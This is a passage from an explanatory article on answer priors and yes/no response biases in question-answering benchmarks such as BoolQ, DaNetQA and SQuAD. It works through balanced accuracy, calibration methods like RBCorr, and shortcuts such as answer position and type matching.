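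The table shows that a dataset's yes rate can also differ between its training, development and test sets. It includes an extended version of BoolQ from *More Bang for Your Buck* (2020), for which annotators altered existing questions to make new ones. The TyDi QA figures leave out questions that Rosenthal and colleagues' annotators found unanswerable.

| Dataset | Training | Development | Test |
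|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 62.3% | 62.2% | 62.3% |
| BoolQ with altered questions | 58.9% | 51.0% | 54.6% |
| DaNetQA | 75.5% | 81.8% | 77.0% |
| TyDi QA, English yes/no questions | 80.5% | 67.5% | not given |

The majority baseline has to be calculated from the same set the model is tested on. A model that scores 78% on TyDi QA's English development questions is about ten points above that set's baseline, but it would be below a baseline calculated from the training set. The development set has only 77 answerable yes/no questions, so part of the difference may be chance.

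### Does the topic predict the answer?

One of BoolQ's creators sorted 200 questions by topic and by the kind of information they ask for. The counts below come from the percentages in the published table.

| Category | Questions | Answer "yes" | Yes rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Topic* | | | |
| Entertainment media | 44 | 29 | 65.9% |
| Nature and science | 44 | 25 | 56.8% |
| Sports | 22 | 12 | 54.5% |
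| Law and government | 20 | 14 | 70.0% |
| History | 10 | 7 | 70.0% |
| Fictional events | 8 | 7 | 87.5% |
| Other | 52 | 34 | 65.4% |
| *Kind of information* | | | |
| Definition | 29 | 16 | 55.2% |
| Existence | 29 | 20 | 69.0% |
| Whether an event occurred | 23 | 17 | 73.9% |
| Other general fact | 59 | 37 | 62.7% |
| Other fact about one entity | 60 | 38 | 63.3% |

The counts are too small to establish the correlation that Clark and colleagues report between the nature of a question and its answer. The most striking rate, 87.5% for fictional events, is seven questions out of eight. If each question had a 62% chance of the answer "yes", at least seven out of eight would be answered "yes" about 13% of the time, and any of the seven topics could have produced such a result.

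We can test the whole table by squaring each category's z-statistic, with the sample's yes rate of 64% as p₀, and adding the squares within each grouping. If topic made no difference, the sum for the seven topics would average about 6, and it is 4.3. For the five kinds of information, the sum is 2.3, where chance would give about 4. The rates therefore vary slightly less than expected from chance alone. This table isn't evidence that topic matters in BoolQ, though a sample of 200 could easily miss a real difference of ten points.

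The evidence for DaNetQA is much stronger. Glushkova and colleagues list the yes rates for its ten most common topics. Nine of the rates are between 75.5% and 87.1%, but the rate for war is 54.7%. That topic has about 283 questions, such as whether the Germans took the city of Kalinin. The gap between its yes rate and the dataset's overall rate of 78% is very unlikely to be due to chance (z ≈ −9).

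### Why a cue may not raise accuracy

Even a well-established topic cue can be useless for beating the majority baseline. Suppose a system knows only the category c of each question. Let w_c be the share of questions in that category and q_c their yes rate. The system does best by giving the more common answer in each category, so its accuracy is

Σ w_c · max(q_c, 1 − q_c)

If every q_c is above one half, "yes" is the more common answer in every category, and the sum becomes Σ w_c · q_c. This is the overall yes rate, which is also the score for always answering "yes". This is why, as Clark and colleagues remark, the topic doesn't help on BoolQ, where the lowest yes rate in any category is 54.5%. The same holds for DaNetQA's ten listed topics, since "yes" is the better guess even for questions about war.

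Clark and colleagues found that the answer in BoolQ is more likely to be "yes" the more often words from the question occur in the passage. But even when the question and passage share no words, 51% of the answers are "yes", and simple classifiers that used word overlap did no better than the majority baseline.

The argument covers only the categories someone has thought of. Definition questions about sports, for example, might have mostly "no" answers, and a model given the whole question could learn that pattern. A question-only baseline tests for this. Clark and colleagues' BERT model reached 64.48% accuracy on the development set from the question alone, compared with 62.17% for always answering "yes".

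A model can improve on that baseline only through its "no" answers, since each correct "no" gains a question and each wrong one loses a question. On a development set of 3,270 questions, a gain of 2.31 points means that correct "no" answers outnumbered wrong ones by about 76. This very small margin supports Clark and colleagues' view that BoolQ's questions don't reveal their answers. With only the passage, the same kind of model reached 66.74%, a net gain of about 149 questions, so the passage seems to be the larger source of cues.

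Accuracy depends only on whether the model's probability for "yes" is above or below one half, so it can hide a cue's effect on that probability. A model trained on DaNetQA might reasonably start from a probability of 0.55 for a question about war and 0.87 for one about history, and answer "yes" to both. Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfident models, also changes the probabilities without changing the answers. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) applied it to several language models, and the probabilities moved closer together while the preferred answers stayed the same.

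The difference between 0.55 and 0.87 becomes important when the model also reads the passage. Suppose a passage contains weak evidence for "no", of a kind that is twice as common with "no" answers as with "yes" answers, whatever the topic. By Bayes' rule, this halves the odds of "yes":

- For the war question, the odds fall from 1.21 to 0.60, so the probability of "yes" is 0.38 and the answer is "no".
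- For the history question, they fall from 6.75 to 3.38, so the probability of "yes" is 0.77 and the answer is "yes".

The same evidence leads to opposite answers depending on whether the question is about war or history. Answering this way is most accurate on further questions from DaNetQA, but it causes errors on questions from a source where the two topics have equal yes rates. So a cue that adds nothing to a question-only score can still determine the answers of a model that sees the full input, especially when the passage is hard to interpret.

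The overall answer prior can affect probabilities in the same way. Glushkova and colleagues trained a Russian BERT model on DaNetQA and found that its probabilities for "yes" were mostly too high, which they attributed to the imbalance between yes and no answers. They therefore used validation data to choose how high that probability had to be for an answer to count as "yes".

### One model at three yes rates

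A model that gets 90% of the "yes" questions and 60% of the "no" questions right has an accuracy of 0.9q + 0.6(1 − q), or 0.6 + 0.3q, where q is the share of questions whose answer is "yes". The table compares this model with one that always answers "yes" and one that gets 60% of the "yes" questions and 90% of the "no" questions right.

| System | 50% "yes" | 62% "yes" | 80% "yes" | Balanced accuracy |
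|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yes" | 50% | 62% | 80% | 50% |
| Right on 90% of "yes" and 60% of "no" | 75% | 78.6% | 84% | 75% |
| Right on 60% of "yes" and 90% of "no" | 75% | 71.4% | 66% | 75% |

The model in the middle row has the same ability in every column, but its accuracy rises from 75% to 84% as "yes" becomes more common, while its lead over always answering "yes" shrinks from 25 points to 4. When more than six sevenths (about 86%) of the answers are "yes", always answering "yes" beats the model. Its mirror image is just as good at telling the two kinds of question apart, but scores 7 points lower than the first model with BoolQ's prior and 18 points lower when 80% of the answers are "yes".

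Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on "yes" questions and its accuracy on "no" questions, so it doesn't depend on how common each answer is. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, and one that leans towards the more common answer gets no advantage from doing so. This makes scores from datasets with different priors easier to compare, though a difference may still come from one dataset having harder questions.

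In one experiment on DaNetQA, accuracy barely changed while performance on the rarer answer, "no", improved. Glushkova and colleagues trained their model on DaNetQA with and without first training it on a related task, deciding whether a text contains the answer to a question. Accuracy was 82.46% without the extra step and 82.63% with it. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the model identifies "no" questions, rose from 57.16 to 63.02. The researchers had reported this measure because "no" was rarer.

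Balanced accuracy doesn't remove cues, however, and a cue can raise it without raising ordinary accuracy. Take 100 questions about war, 55 of them with the answer "yes", and 100 about history, 87 of them with the answer "yes". A system that uses only the topic, answering "no" to everything about war and "yes" to everything about history, gets 66% right, which is worse than the 71% for always answering "yes". Its balanced accuracy is 69%, since it is right on 87 of the 142 "yes" questions and 45 of the 58 "no" questions. A model's balanced accuracy should therefore be compared with that of a partial-input baseline, as well as with 50%.

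Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which answer a model is better at, as the last two rows of the table illustrate, so it is best to report the accuracy for each answer as well. Accuracy on the rarer answer can be unreliable when there are few such questions. TyDi QA's English development set has 25 "no" questions, so each one changes balanced accuracy by two points.

### BoolQ scores from 2019 to 2026

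In 2019, Clark and colleagues trained a network on BoolQ alone that averaged 69.6% on the development set, about seven points above always answering "yes". Their best model, BERT trained on MNLI's sentence pairs and then on BoolQ, reached 80.4% on the test set. They compared this with human accuracy of 90%, the agreement figure from the 110 questions.

Several models now score around 90% on BoolQ without the evaluators having trained them on it. On a sample of 500 questions drawn by Geuter and colleagues, two open models of about 30 billion parameters, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B, scored 92.6% and 91.6%. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) used the full development set of 3,270 questions. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for fixed answers instead of text, scored 91.3%, Qwen3.8-27B scored 87.6%, and the much smaller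 Gemma-4-E4B scored 82.2%. All of these models answered without writing out any reasoning.

Small models can fall below the majority baseline. *HobbyLM* (2026) reports 49.82% on BoolQ for a one-billion-parameter model with only general pre-training. A system that ignored the passage and answered "yes" half the time would average 50%, so this model may be guessing, and it evidently gains nothing from BoolQ's answer prior.

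An overall score also limits how much the prior can explain, because even a model that gets every "yes" question right must get the rest of its score from "no" questions. The 2019 network, which scored 69.6%, must have answered at least 20% of the "no" questions correctly, and the best BERT model, which scored 80.4%, at least 48%. That BERT model could in principle have reached its score while doing no better than a coin toss on "no" questions. Jev, which scored 91.3%, must have answered at least 77% of them correctly. Leaning towards "yes" therefore can't account for the high scores of 2026, although it may account for some of the remaining errors.

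Memorization is harder to rule out. BoolQ has been public since 2019, and the company behind Jev hasn't published its training data, so Deußer and colleagues can't exclude the possibility that Jev saw the questions in training. Training directly on BoolQ no longer seems to help the larger open models. Geuter and colleagues fine-tuned such models on a mixture that included BoolQ's training set, and Gemma 4 31B went from 92.6% to 92.3% on the sample, a difference well within chance variation. Either the model had already learned everything it could from the training set, including the answer prior, or it was already close to the highest score possible with these labels.

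That limit is probably not far above 92%. A perfect reader would disagree with the 5 labels in 110 that Clark and colleagues found to be plain errors, and with some of the six debatable ones. If it disagreed with three of the six debatable ones, it would score 92.7%. This estimate rests on eleven questions and could easily be off by several points. But it explains how a model can exceed the human 90% without reading better than people do, since each score measures agreement with another set of imperfect answers.

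Rosenthal and colleagues later had five annotators re-answer 247 of BoolQ's development questions. The majority agreed with the original label on 85.0% of them, gave the opposite answer on 6.5%, and considered 19.4% unanswerable (the groups overlap). The 6.5% is close to Clark and colleagues' rate of plain errors. The share of unanswerable questions is harder to interpret, because these annotators saw about 500 words from a different version of Wikipedia instead of the original passage. If some of BoolQ's original passages don't contain the answer, a model can match the label only through outside knowledge, a cue or a guess, and "yes" is the better guess.

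Bad labels may not explain all the remaining errors on BoolQ. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) took samples from fifteen older benchmarks, not including BoolQ, and inspected by hand every question that at least one of several strong models got wrong. In the three reading datasets, SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and DROP, they found problems with up to 30% of the examples, mostly because the questions allowed more answers than the dataset listed. After they corrected or removed the faulty examples, most of the benchmarks still had no model with a perfect score. Cleaning BoolQ in the same way might also reveal real failures among the last 7 or 8% of questions.

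Label errors also affect the two answers unequally when the prior is skewed. Suppose annotators mislabel 5% of questions, regardless of the true answer, and the dataset ends up with BoolQ's yes rate. Because there are more true "yes" questions to mislabel, about 8% of the "no" labels are wrong, compared with about 3% of the "yes" labels. A perfect reader would then appear worse at "no" questions. Real errors may be more lopsided. *RePOPE* (2025), which corrects the labels of a yes/no benchmark about objects in images, found errors unevenly spread between "yes" and "no" questions. When a model's overall accuracy is high, lower accuracy on "no" questions is therefore weak evidence that it relies on the answer prior, unless someone has checked the labels.

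## Whether models themselves lean towards yes or no

An answer prior is a property of a dataset, but a model can also have a response bias, which means it gives one answer more often than that answer is correct. This bias can favour the less common answer. For example, a model may answer "no" too often on a dataset where, as in BoolQ, about 62% of the correct answers are "yes". The table shows an invented model with this bias, tested on 100 questions.

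| | Model says "yes" | Model says "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer "yes" | 40 | 22 | 62 |
| Correct answer "no" | 2 | 36 | 38 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

The last column gives the answer prior, 62 "yes" to 38 "no", which would be the same for any model. The bottom row shows the response bias. The model answered "yes" 42 times, 20 fewer than the correct number, because it gave 22 wrong "no" answers and only 2 wrong "yes" answers. A model that had learned the answer prior as a shortcut would make most of its errors on questions whose correct answer is "no".

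This model is right on 65% of the "yes" questions and 95% of the "no" questions. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a gap of −30 points, and a negative gap means the model leans towards "no". On a balanced dataset, the gap also equals the share of "yes" answers the model gives minus the share of "no" answers, so studies that count answers can be compared directly with studies that measure accuracy on each kind of question.

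A model might get more "yes" questions wrong than "no" questions because it prefers the word "no", or because it often overlooks the relevant sentence in the passage. To tell these apart, researchers have to change the wording and check whether the model still favours the same word.

### Yes in some studies, no in others

In 2023, Dentella and colleagues asked several language models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct, and concluded that the models were biased towards "yes". The models could answer freely, but the human participants had to press one of two keys. In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024), Hu, Mahowald and colleagues gave four OpenAI models the prompt the humans had seen, which asks for "C" if the sentence is correct and "N" if it isn't. The bias disappeared in every model except davinci2, and GPT-3.5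 Turbo and GPT-4 were more accurate than the humans. The new prompt forced a choice and also removed the word "yes", so the result doesn't show which change mattered.

Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, tested 16 open models from four families on two balanced datasets. COMPS asks about general knowledge, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. EWoK gives one sentence of context, for example that Chao is making Yan's job easier, and asks whether Chao is helping Yan. When the prompt contained only the question and any context, all four families leaned towards "yes" on COMPS, but three (MPT, Qwen and OLMo) leaned towards "no" on EWoK. Adding an instruction and two worked examples changed the MPT models' lean on COMPS from "yes" to "no". Models further trained to follow instructions were less biased on average than their base models.

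*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026), by the same two researchers, reports a more uniform pattern in newer models. All 12 models tested leaned moderately towards "no" on COMPS, EWoK, arithmetic questions and a yes/no version of bAbI. In one of the extreme cases, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer to 91% of the balanced bAbI questions, with 59% accuracy. If that answer was "no", as the general pattern suggests, the model got practically every "no" question right but only about 18% of the "yes" questions. These prompts contained two worked examples, and models tend to favour the answer of the last example, so the order of the examples may explain part of the leaning.

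Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models share the human habit of agreeing with whatever a survey asks. Five models judged legal texts in English, German and Polish, with each question worded in several ways. A neutral prompt offered two named options, such as "valid" or "void". Another asked whether the clause was valid, and a third asked whether the model disagreed that it was valid. The table shows how often the models chose the second option ("void" in this example) on the English tasks, calculated from Braun's counts.

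| Model | Neutral prompt | Yes/no prompt, by saying "no" | "Disagree" prompt, by saying "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.1% | 41.0% | 59.0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20.3% | 61.5% | 78.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12.1% | 29.3% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.9% | 62.8% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4o | 37.3% | 63.2% | 56.5% |

Braun concludes that in English the models favour the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. The middle column fits this, but the last one doesn't. Under the "disagree" prompt, "no" stands for the first option, so a model that favoured "no" would choose the second option less often than under the neutral prompt. All five chose it more often. Braun compares "no" answers to the "disagree" prompt with second-option answers to the neutral one, so the two counts are for different options. The counts better fit a tendency to reject the first option, whichever word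 expresses the rejection. They also don't show that the neutral prompt was unbiased, since the shift towards "no" often raised accuracy.

Braun found no consistent direction in German or Polish. In German, switching from the neutral to the yes/no prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-option answers from 311 to 721 out of 755, while GPT-4o's fell from 623 to 472.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) reports the largest differences between models. Hasan and colleagues tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably" and "might", for example whether someone who might be at a party will probably be there. Fifteen models leaned towards "yes" and fourteen towards "no". The gap was +84 points for Qwen3 0.6B and −66 for Gemma 4 E2B. Larger commercial models had smaller gaps, at +10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, −25 for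 Claude Opus 4.7 and −34 for GPT-5.4-mini. The paper also reports the lower of each model's two accuracies, because a model that always gives the same answer scores zero on this measure and a coin toss scores 50%. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50%.

Some of these gaps probably come from the negated questions. On questions without negation, Opus 4.7 was right on 89% of those with the answer "yes" and 87% of those with the answer "no", so it hardly leaned at all. On negated questions, the figures were 25% and 76%. One negated question states that Savir might be at the party and asks whether it is false that he will probably be there. The benchmark's answer is "yes", because "might" doesn't imply "probably". But "might" doesn't rule out "probably" either, so "no" is defensible. Gemma 4 31B had a gap of −20 points overall, yet it answered nearly every question correctly when asked whether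 a conclusion was valid or invalid, a wording that avoids this problem.

The wording of a negation also affects the answer. Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" to 23.5% of the questions that used "incorrect" or "invalid", and to 84.5% of the same questions with "not correct" or "not valid". People often use "Is it not correct that ...?" to invite agreement, and the model may have interpreted it that way.

The models still differ when we leave out the negated questions. Sonnet 4.6 was right on 99% of the remaining "yes" questions and 65% of the "no" questions, while Gemma 4 E2B was right on 45% and 99%. The direction of the lean therefore depends on the model, but also on the questions. Llama 3.1 8B, which leaned heavily towards one answer on bAbI, had a gap of only +3 points in Hasan and colleagues' test, where its accuracy was close to chance. Wang and Shi (2025), in *Logical forms complement probability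 in understanding language model (and human) performance*, found that models tend towards "yes" in logic questions with "may" and towards "no" in the same questions with "must". Some models also answer "false" more often as the input gets longer.

### The verdict, the word and the place on the page

In the prompt "Do you approve? Answer yes or no", the answer "no" rejects what the question proposes, but it is also a particular word and the last option printed. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, argues that a leaning towards any of these will look like a bias towards "no". The usual check is to reverse the question and ask "Do you oppose?" A model with a consistent judgment should then switch between "yes" and "no". If it doesn't, something other than its judgment affects the answer, but this check alone can't identify what.

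Huang therefore varies the parts of the prompt separately. Combining the two questions with the two printed orders, "yes or no" and "no or yes", gives four prompts. Suppose a model has no view of its own on the dilemma:

- If it prefers the word "no", it answers "no" to all four prompts.
- If it prefers the first option printed, it answers "yes" to both questions in the order "yes or no" and "no" to both in the order "no or yes".

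Another set of prompts replaces "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, though a model can still lean towards one verdict without those words. Huang also measures each model's view on a graded scale to compare with its yes/no answers.

Huang tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models with this design on twenty moral dilemmas, using different amounts of reasoning, in about 1.35 million trials. The largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the word and the position. Several of the newest models seemed unbiased when Huang only reversed the question, but had a strong verdict bias. For GPT-5.6-Luna at its lowest reasoning setting, the apparent bias was −0.08 and the verdict component was +0.42, so the other components must have roughly cancelled it out. In Gemini 3 Flash, a bias towards the word "no" counteracted a bias towards the first option.

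Reasoning before answering reduced some components of the bias but not others. With maximum reasoning, Sonnet 4.6's bias towards one printed position shrank from −0.13 to −0.02, but its bias towards one word persisted. The biases were largest on dilemmas where a model was close to undecided. A model can therefore look unbiased on a test where it is sure of most answers, even if it would be heavily biased on harder questions.

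Earlier work on question answering also suggests that the word "no" itself contributes to the leaning. *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment* (2024) reported that models lean towards "no" when reasoning tasks are recast as yes/no questions. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) tested whether this reflects the meaning of the answer or its form. They asked the same questions once with "yes" or "no" as the answer and once with a choice between two spelled-out answers. In all four models, including GPT-4o, the leaning towards the negative answer was consistently smaller with spelled-out answers. They measure negative bias as half the difference between the two leanings, to exclude errors that the model would make in either format.

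They then sorted the questions by whether a model knew the right answer, believed a wrong one or didn't know. The bias was strongest when the model didn't know. Supplying a relevant text or allowing "I don't know" generally reduced it, so a benchmark with passages should be less affected than one that tests memory. Asking the models to reason step by step tended to increase the bias, but in Huang's newer models substantial reasoning reduced the largest word and position effects.

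Huang's distinction explains part of the conflict between the studies. It fits the finding that the "yes" bias disappeared when Hu and colleagues used the letters C and N, and it explains how Braun's models could seem to favour "no" under one prompt and "yes" under another. In both cases, a single count of answer words doesn't show whether the preference for a word or the verdict changed. A binary format can also change the verdicts. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), the average share of value statements that models supported fell from 74.5% on a continuous scale to 60.7% when they had to say "yes" to show support. Those figures alone don't show whether the models were avoiding the word "yes" or judging the statements differently.

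But the distinction doesn't explain why three model families leaned towards "yes" on COMPS and "no" on EWoK. The prompts didn't list options, and both datasets used the same answer words. The content of the questions must have mattered, perhaps because the models knew less about some of them, as Song and colleagues' results would suggest. Huang's moral dilemmas also have no agreed correct answers, so the components may differ in size when a model has to answer from a passage.

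A bias towards one word can also produce contradictions outside moral questions. For example, a model with a strong bias towards "no" may answer "no" to both "Is X older than Y?" and "Is Y older than X?", even if it has learned that their ages differ.

### Calibration with a blank input

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) proposed correcting a model's response bias by measuring which answer it tends to give when there is no real question to answer. The method is for prompts with worked examples, which can affect the answer in arbitrary ways. Reversing the order of two example film reviews reduced the accuracy of a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters from 88.5% to 51.3%.

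One method for correcting a model's bias towards certain answers keeps the instruction and the examples but replaces the test question with a content-free input, such as "N/A". The model's probabilities for the possible answers then serve as an estimate of its bias. For each real question, the researcher divides each answer's probability by its probability for the content-free input, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

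Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and "no" 0.7 for the blank input. For a real question, it gives "yes" 0.4 and "no" 0.6, so its uncorrected answer is "no". The correction divides each probability by its value for the blank input, which gives 0.4/0.3 ≈ 1.33 for "yes" and 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86 for "no". After rescaling, the probability of "yes" is 1.33/(1.33 + 0.86) ≈ 0.61, so the answer changes to "yes". This happens because the question raised the probability of "yes" from 0.3 to 0.4 and lowered that of "no" from 0.7 to 0.6.

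With two possible answers, this calibration is the same as moving the threshold for "yes" from 0.5 to 0.3. It can't change how the model ranks questions by their probability of "yes", so it can't correct the ranking when questions whose answer is "no" are placed above questions whose answer is "yes".

The method also depends on the blank input being neutral. Without calibration, Zhao and colleagues measured 66.5% accuracy on SST-2, a set of film reviews. Accuracy rose to 69.1% with "the" as the blank input, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.0% with an average over three blank inputs. A neutral input is harder to find for tasks that combine two texts. *Batch Calibration* (2023) notes that when "N/A" replaces both a question and its candidate answer sentence, the two texts match exactly, which the model may treat as a sign that the sentence answers the question. A blank passage with a blank question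 could mislead a model in the same way.

In their 2025 study, Bhatt and Ivanova tried to correct models' bias towards "yes" or "no" using the probabilities of the two words after only the marker that begins a text. With worked examples in the prompt, the correction reversed the average bias on EWoK, leaving it about as large as before, and removed only about 56% of the bias on COMPS.

Calibration can also lower a benchmark score while making the model less biased, because it removes the model's leaning without replacing it with the dataset's answer prior. On BoolQ, removing a slight leaning towards "yes" may lower a model's ordinary accuracy even if its balanced accuracy rises.

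### What RBCorr gains

RBCorr, the method in Bhatt and Ivanova's 2026 paper, estimates the bias from real questions. It takes about 100 questions, half with the answer "yes" and half with "no", and averages the log probability the model gives to "yes" and, separately, to "no". For each remaining question, it subtracts each average from the log probability of that answer and picks the answer with the higher result. This also changes the threshold, but the size of the change is estimated from the dataset itself.

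The table gives Bhatt and Ivanova's results for two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on balanced yes/no datasets, with two worked examples in the prompt. The last two columns show the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Dataset | Version | Accuracy before | With blank-input calibration | With RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Base | 74.2% | +11.8 | +12.4 |
| Arithmetic | Instruction-tuned | 78.8% | +3.2 | +5.8 |
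| bAbI | Base | 59.0% | +11.8 | +28.9 |
| bAbI | Instruction-tuned | 86.6% | +2.8 | +2.1 |
| COMPS | Base | 79.0% | +6.9 | +8.0 |
| COMPS | Instruction-tuned | 86.3% | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| EWoK | Base | 65.9% | +6.6 | +6.6 |
| EWoK | Instruction-tuned | 75.0% | +0.7 | +0.5 |

RBCorr raised the base model's accuracy by 14 points on average and the instruction-tuned model's by about 2. On bAbI, the base model's accuracy rose from 59.0% to 87.9%, so it could already tell most "yes" questions from "no" questions, but its leaning had hidden this. The instruction-tuned model's accuracy on the two kinds of bAbI question differed by about 26 points. RBCorr removed nearly all of this gap but raised overall accuracy by only 2.1 points, because the new threshold also turned some correct answers into wrong ones.

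These results come from a single pair of small models, but they suggest that response bias can greatly distort the scores of base models and matters less for instruction-tuned ones. The bias may also explain some scores below the majority baseline. For example, HobbyLM's score of about 50% on BoolQ could come from guessing, or from partly understanding the passages but leaning towards "no".

RBCorr's main practical drawback is that it needs labelled questions to build a balanced sample. Batch Calibration avoids this by averaging over unlabelled test questions, and it gained nearly as much on bAbI (26.5 points for the base model). However, on a dataset where one answer is correct more often than the other, the average would combine the model's bias with that real imbalance. On BoolQ, subtracting the average could push even an unbiased model towards "no".

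A correction for response bias usually works only under the conditions in which it was measured. Bhatt and Ivanova applied corrections from one dataset, model or prompt format to another, and counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the improvement in both bias and accuracy. About 22% of transfers between datasets succeeded, as did about 10% of those between models or between prompt formats. This is further evidence against treating response bias as a fixed trait that a single number can describe.

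### Patterns in the prompt's examples

In in-context learning, a model learns a task from worked examples, without any change to its weights. But it can also learn an accidental pattern in the examples' answers. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) tested for this with NonsenseQA, 1,000 multiple-choice questions made of random words. Each has four options, also random words, and one is arbitrarily marked as correct, so a model should score about 25%.

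The researchers put five answered examples before each question and tested 13 open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. When the correct options stayed in their original random positions, all the models scored about 25%. The researchers then moved the correct option to the same position in the examples and the test question, so that it was always, say, option B. Some models then had median scores above 95%, and none averaged below 40%. GPT-OSS referred to the examples' answers in its reasoning, while Qwen3 8B followed the pattern without mentioning it.

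These high scores show that models can pick up the position of the correct answers from five examples. A built-in preference for one letter couldn't explain them, because it wouldn't help at every position. Following the examples' pattern is arguably sensible when the questions are meaningless, and it wouldn't raise the score on a benchmark whose correct options are in random positions. It becomes a problem when the examples and the test questions share a pattern, as they can in a yes/no dataset with a skewed answer prior. If a researcher draws five examples at random from a dataset with a 62% yes rate, at least four will have the answer "yes" about 37% of the time. A model could then pick up the prior from the prompt without any training on the dataset.

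Nowak and colleagues reduced the effect by putting a dash before every option instead of a letter and asking the model to write out the full text of its answer. A second model then matched that text to the closest option. With this format, eight of the 13 models averaged about 25% on NonsenseQA even when the correct option stayed in one position. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B still scored well above chance at every position.

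## Question words and the kind of answer they announce

In extractive question answering, a system can sometimes find the answer from a single word of the question. Consider this invented passage:

*Marta Lind opened a bakery in Halden in 1931. Her nephew ran it with two assistants.*

The word "when" in "When did Marta Lind open her bakery?" calls for a time. The passage contains only one, so a system can correctly answer "1931" while ignoring the rest of the question, which is called type matching. The same system would also answer "1931" if asked when the nephew retired, even though the passage doesn't include that date.

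Suppose the passage continues, "The bakery moved to Oslo in 1958." Type matching leaves two candidates, 1931 and 1958, and gives no way to choose between them. A random choice is right half the time, or one time in k with k candidates. To do better, the system has to use the word "open".

Shinoda and colleagues use this difference to sort examples automatically. They use software that recognises names, dates and similar entities to count the phrases in each passage that have the same type as the answer. Type matching solves the example if there is only one such phrase. They treat examples with two or more as anti-shortcut examples. They leave out answers that aren't named entities, such as "gravity", so their method doesn't cover many "what" and "why" questions.

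### Matching types and nearby words

When several phrases have the right type, a system can pick the one closest to words from the question. *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017) suggested that type matching and lexical overlap are together enough for much of SQuAD. In one example, the question is when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage lists two palaces and the church, each followed by a range of years. All three ranges could answer a "when" question, but only "1688-1692" comes right after the church's name.

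They built a small neural network that follows this procedure closely. It takes the expected answer type from the question word or, after "what" and "which", from the noun phrase that follows. It then scores every stretch of up to ten words in the passage on how well it fits that type, and adds a second score that depends on how many of the question's words occur within 5, 10 and 20 words on either side. It answers with the stretch that has the highest total. The network never processes the question as a sentence, yet its F1 on SQuAD's development set was 56.2, compared with 51.0 for the baseline that Rajpurkar and colleagues had published with the dataset.

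The stronger system, FastQA, processes the passage with a recurrent network, which takes word order into account. A basic version scored 58.2. Marking each passage word that also occurs in the question raised this to 71.8, and the finished system scored 77.1 on the test set. The best single model on SQuAD's public leaderboard at the time had a considerably more complex design and scored 77.9.

FastQA could have learned more than the simple procedure, so Weissenborn and colleagues inspected some of its answers by hand. They judged that the procedure accounted for 44 of 50 correct answers and about 35 of 55 errors. The errors are better evidence that FastQA relied on the procedure, because a system that understood the passages would also have given the correct answers but would have had no reason to make the procedure's mistakes. One question it got wrong was on what date Fresno had its record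 low temperature. The passage gives the date of the record high, July 8, 1905, and then that of the record low, January 6, 1913. Both fit "what date", but "Fresno" is closer to the date of the record high.

### Questions cut to their first words

FastQA's results don't show how much the question word contributes without the lexical overlap. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, measured this by giving two neural systems the full passage but only the first one, two or four words of each question. They seem to have trained the systems on complete questions, so a system trained on fragments might do better.

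The table shows seven of their twelve datasets. NewsQA has questions about CNN articles, and TriviaQA has quiz questions paired with Wikipedia text. AddSent is a version of SQuAD in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a misleading sentence to each passage. QAngaroo's questions are database entries with a blank, and MCTest has multiple-choice questions about short stories. The scores are F1 for the first five datasets and accuracy for MCTest and RACE, where guessing gives 25%.

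| Dataset | Full question | First four words | First two | First word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.2 | 44.6 | 25.0 | 14.9 |
| AddSent | 50.4 | 29.7 | 17.8 | 10.6 |
| NewsQA | 56.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 23.8 |
| TriviaQA | 49.3 | 25.0 | 18.5 | 12.5 |
| QAngaroo | 49.3 | 49.1 | 48.0 | 47.5 |
| MCTest | 34.3 | 36.1 | 33.9 | 34.9 |
| RACE | 42.7 | 38.4 | 37.7 | 36.4 |

On SQuAD, a system given only the first word of each question gets about a fifth of its full score. For example, it correctly answered a question about when hackers got into Sony Pictures' e-mail system from "When" alone, because the passage contains only one time. With the first four words, which often include a noun such as "year" or "religion", it gets little more than half of its full score.

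QAngaroo gives almost the opposite result. Its questions look like "country_of_citizenship Henry VI of England", so the first word names the exact relation. Keeping only that word lowers the system's score by less than two points on average. This is a very strong form of type matching, but it may reflect the dataset more than the system. Sugawara and colleagues read 60 of the questions and found that, for more than a third, the passages didn't reasonably support an answer.

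The small differences on MCTest and RACE need another explanation, because the options in a multiple-choice question usually all have the right type. Sugawara and colleagues suspect that the passage mentions wrong options less often. The system was also weak and had hardly learned to use the question, since it did slightly worse on MCTest with the full question than with only the first word.

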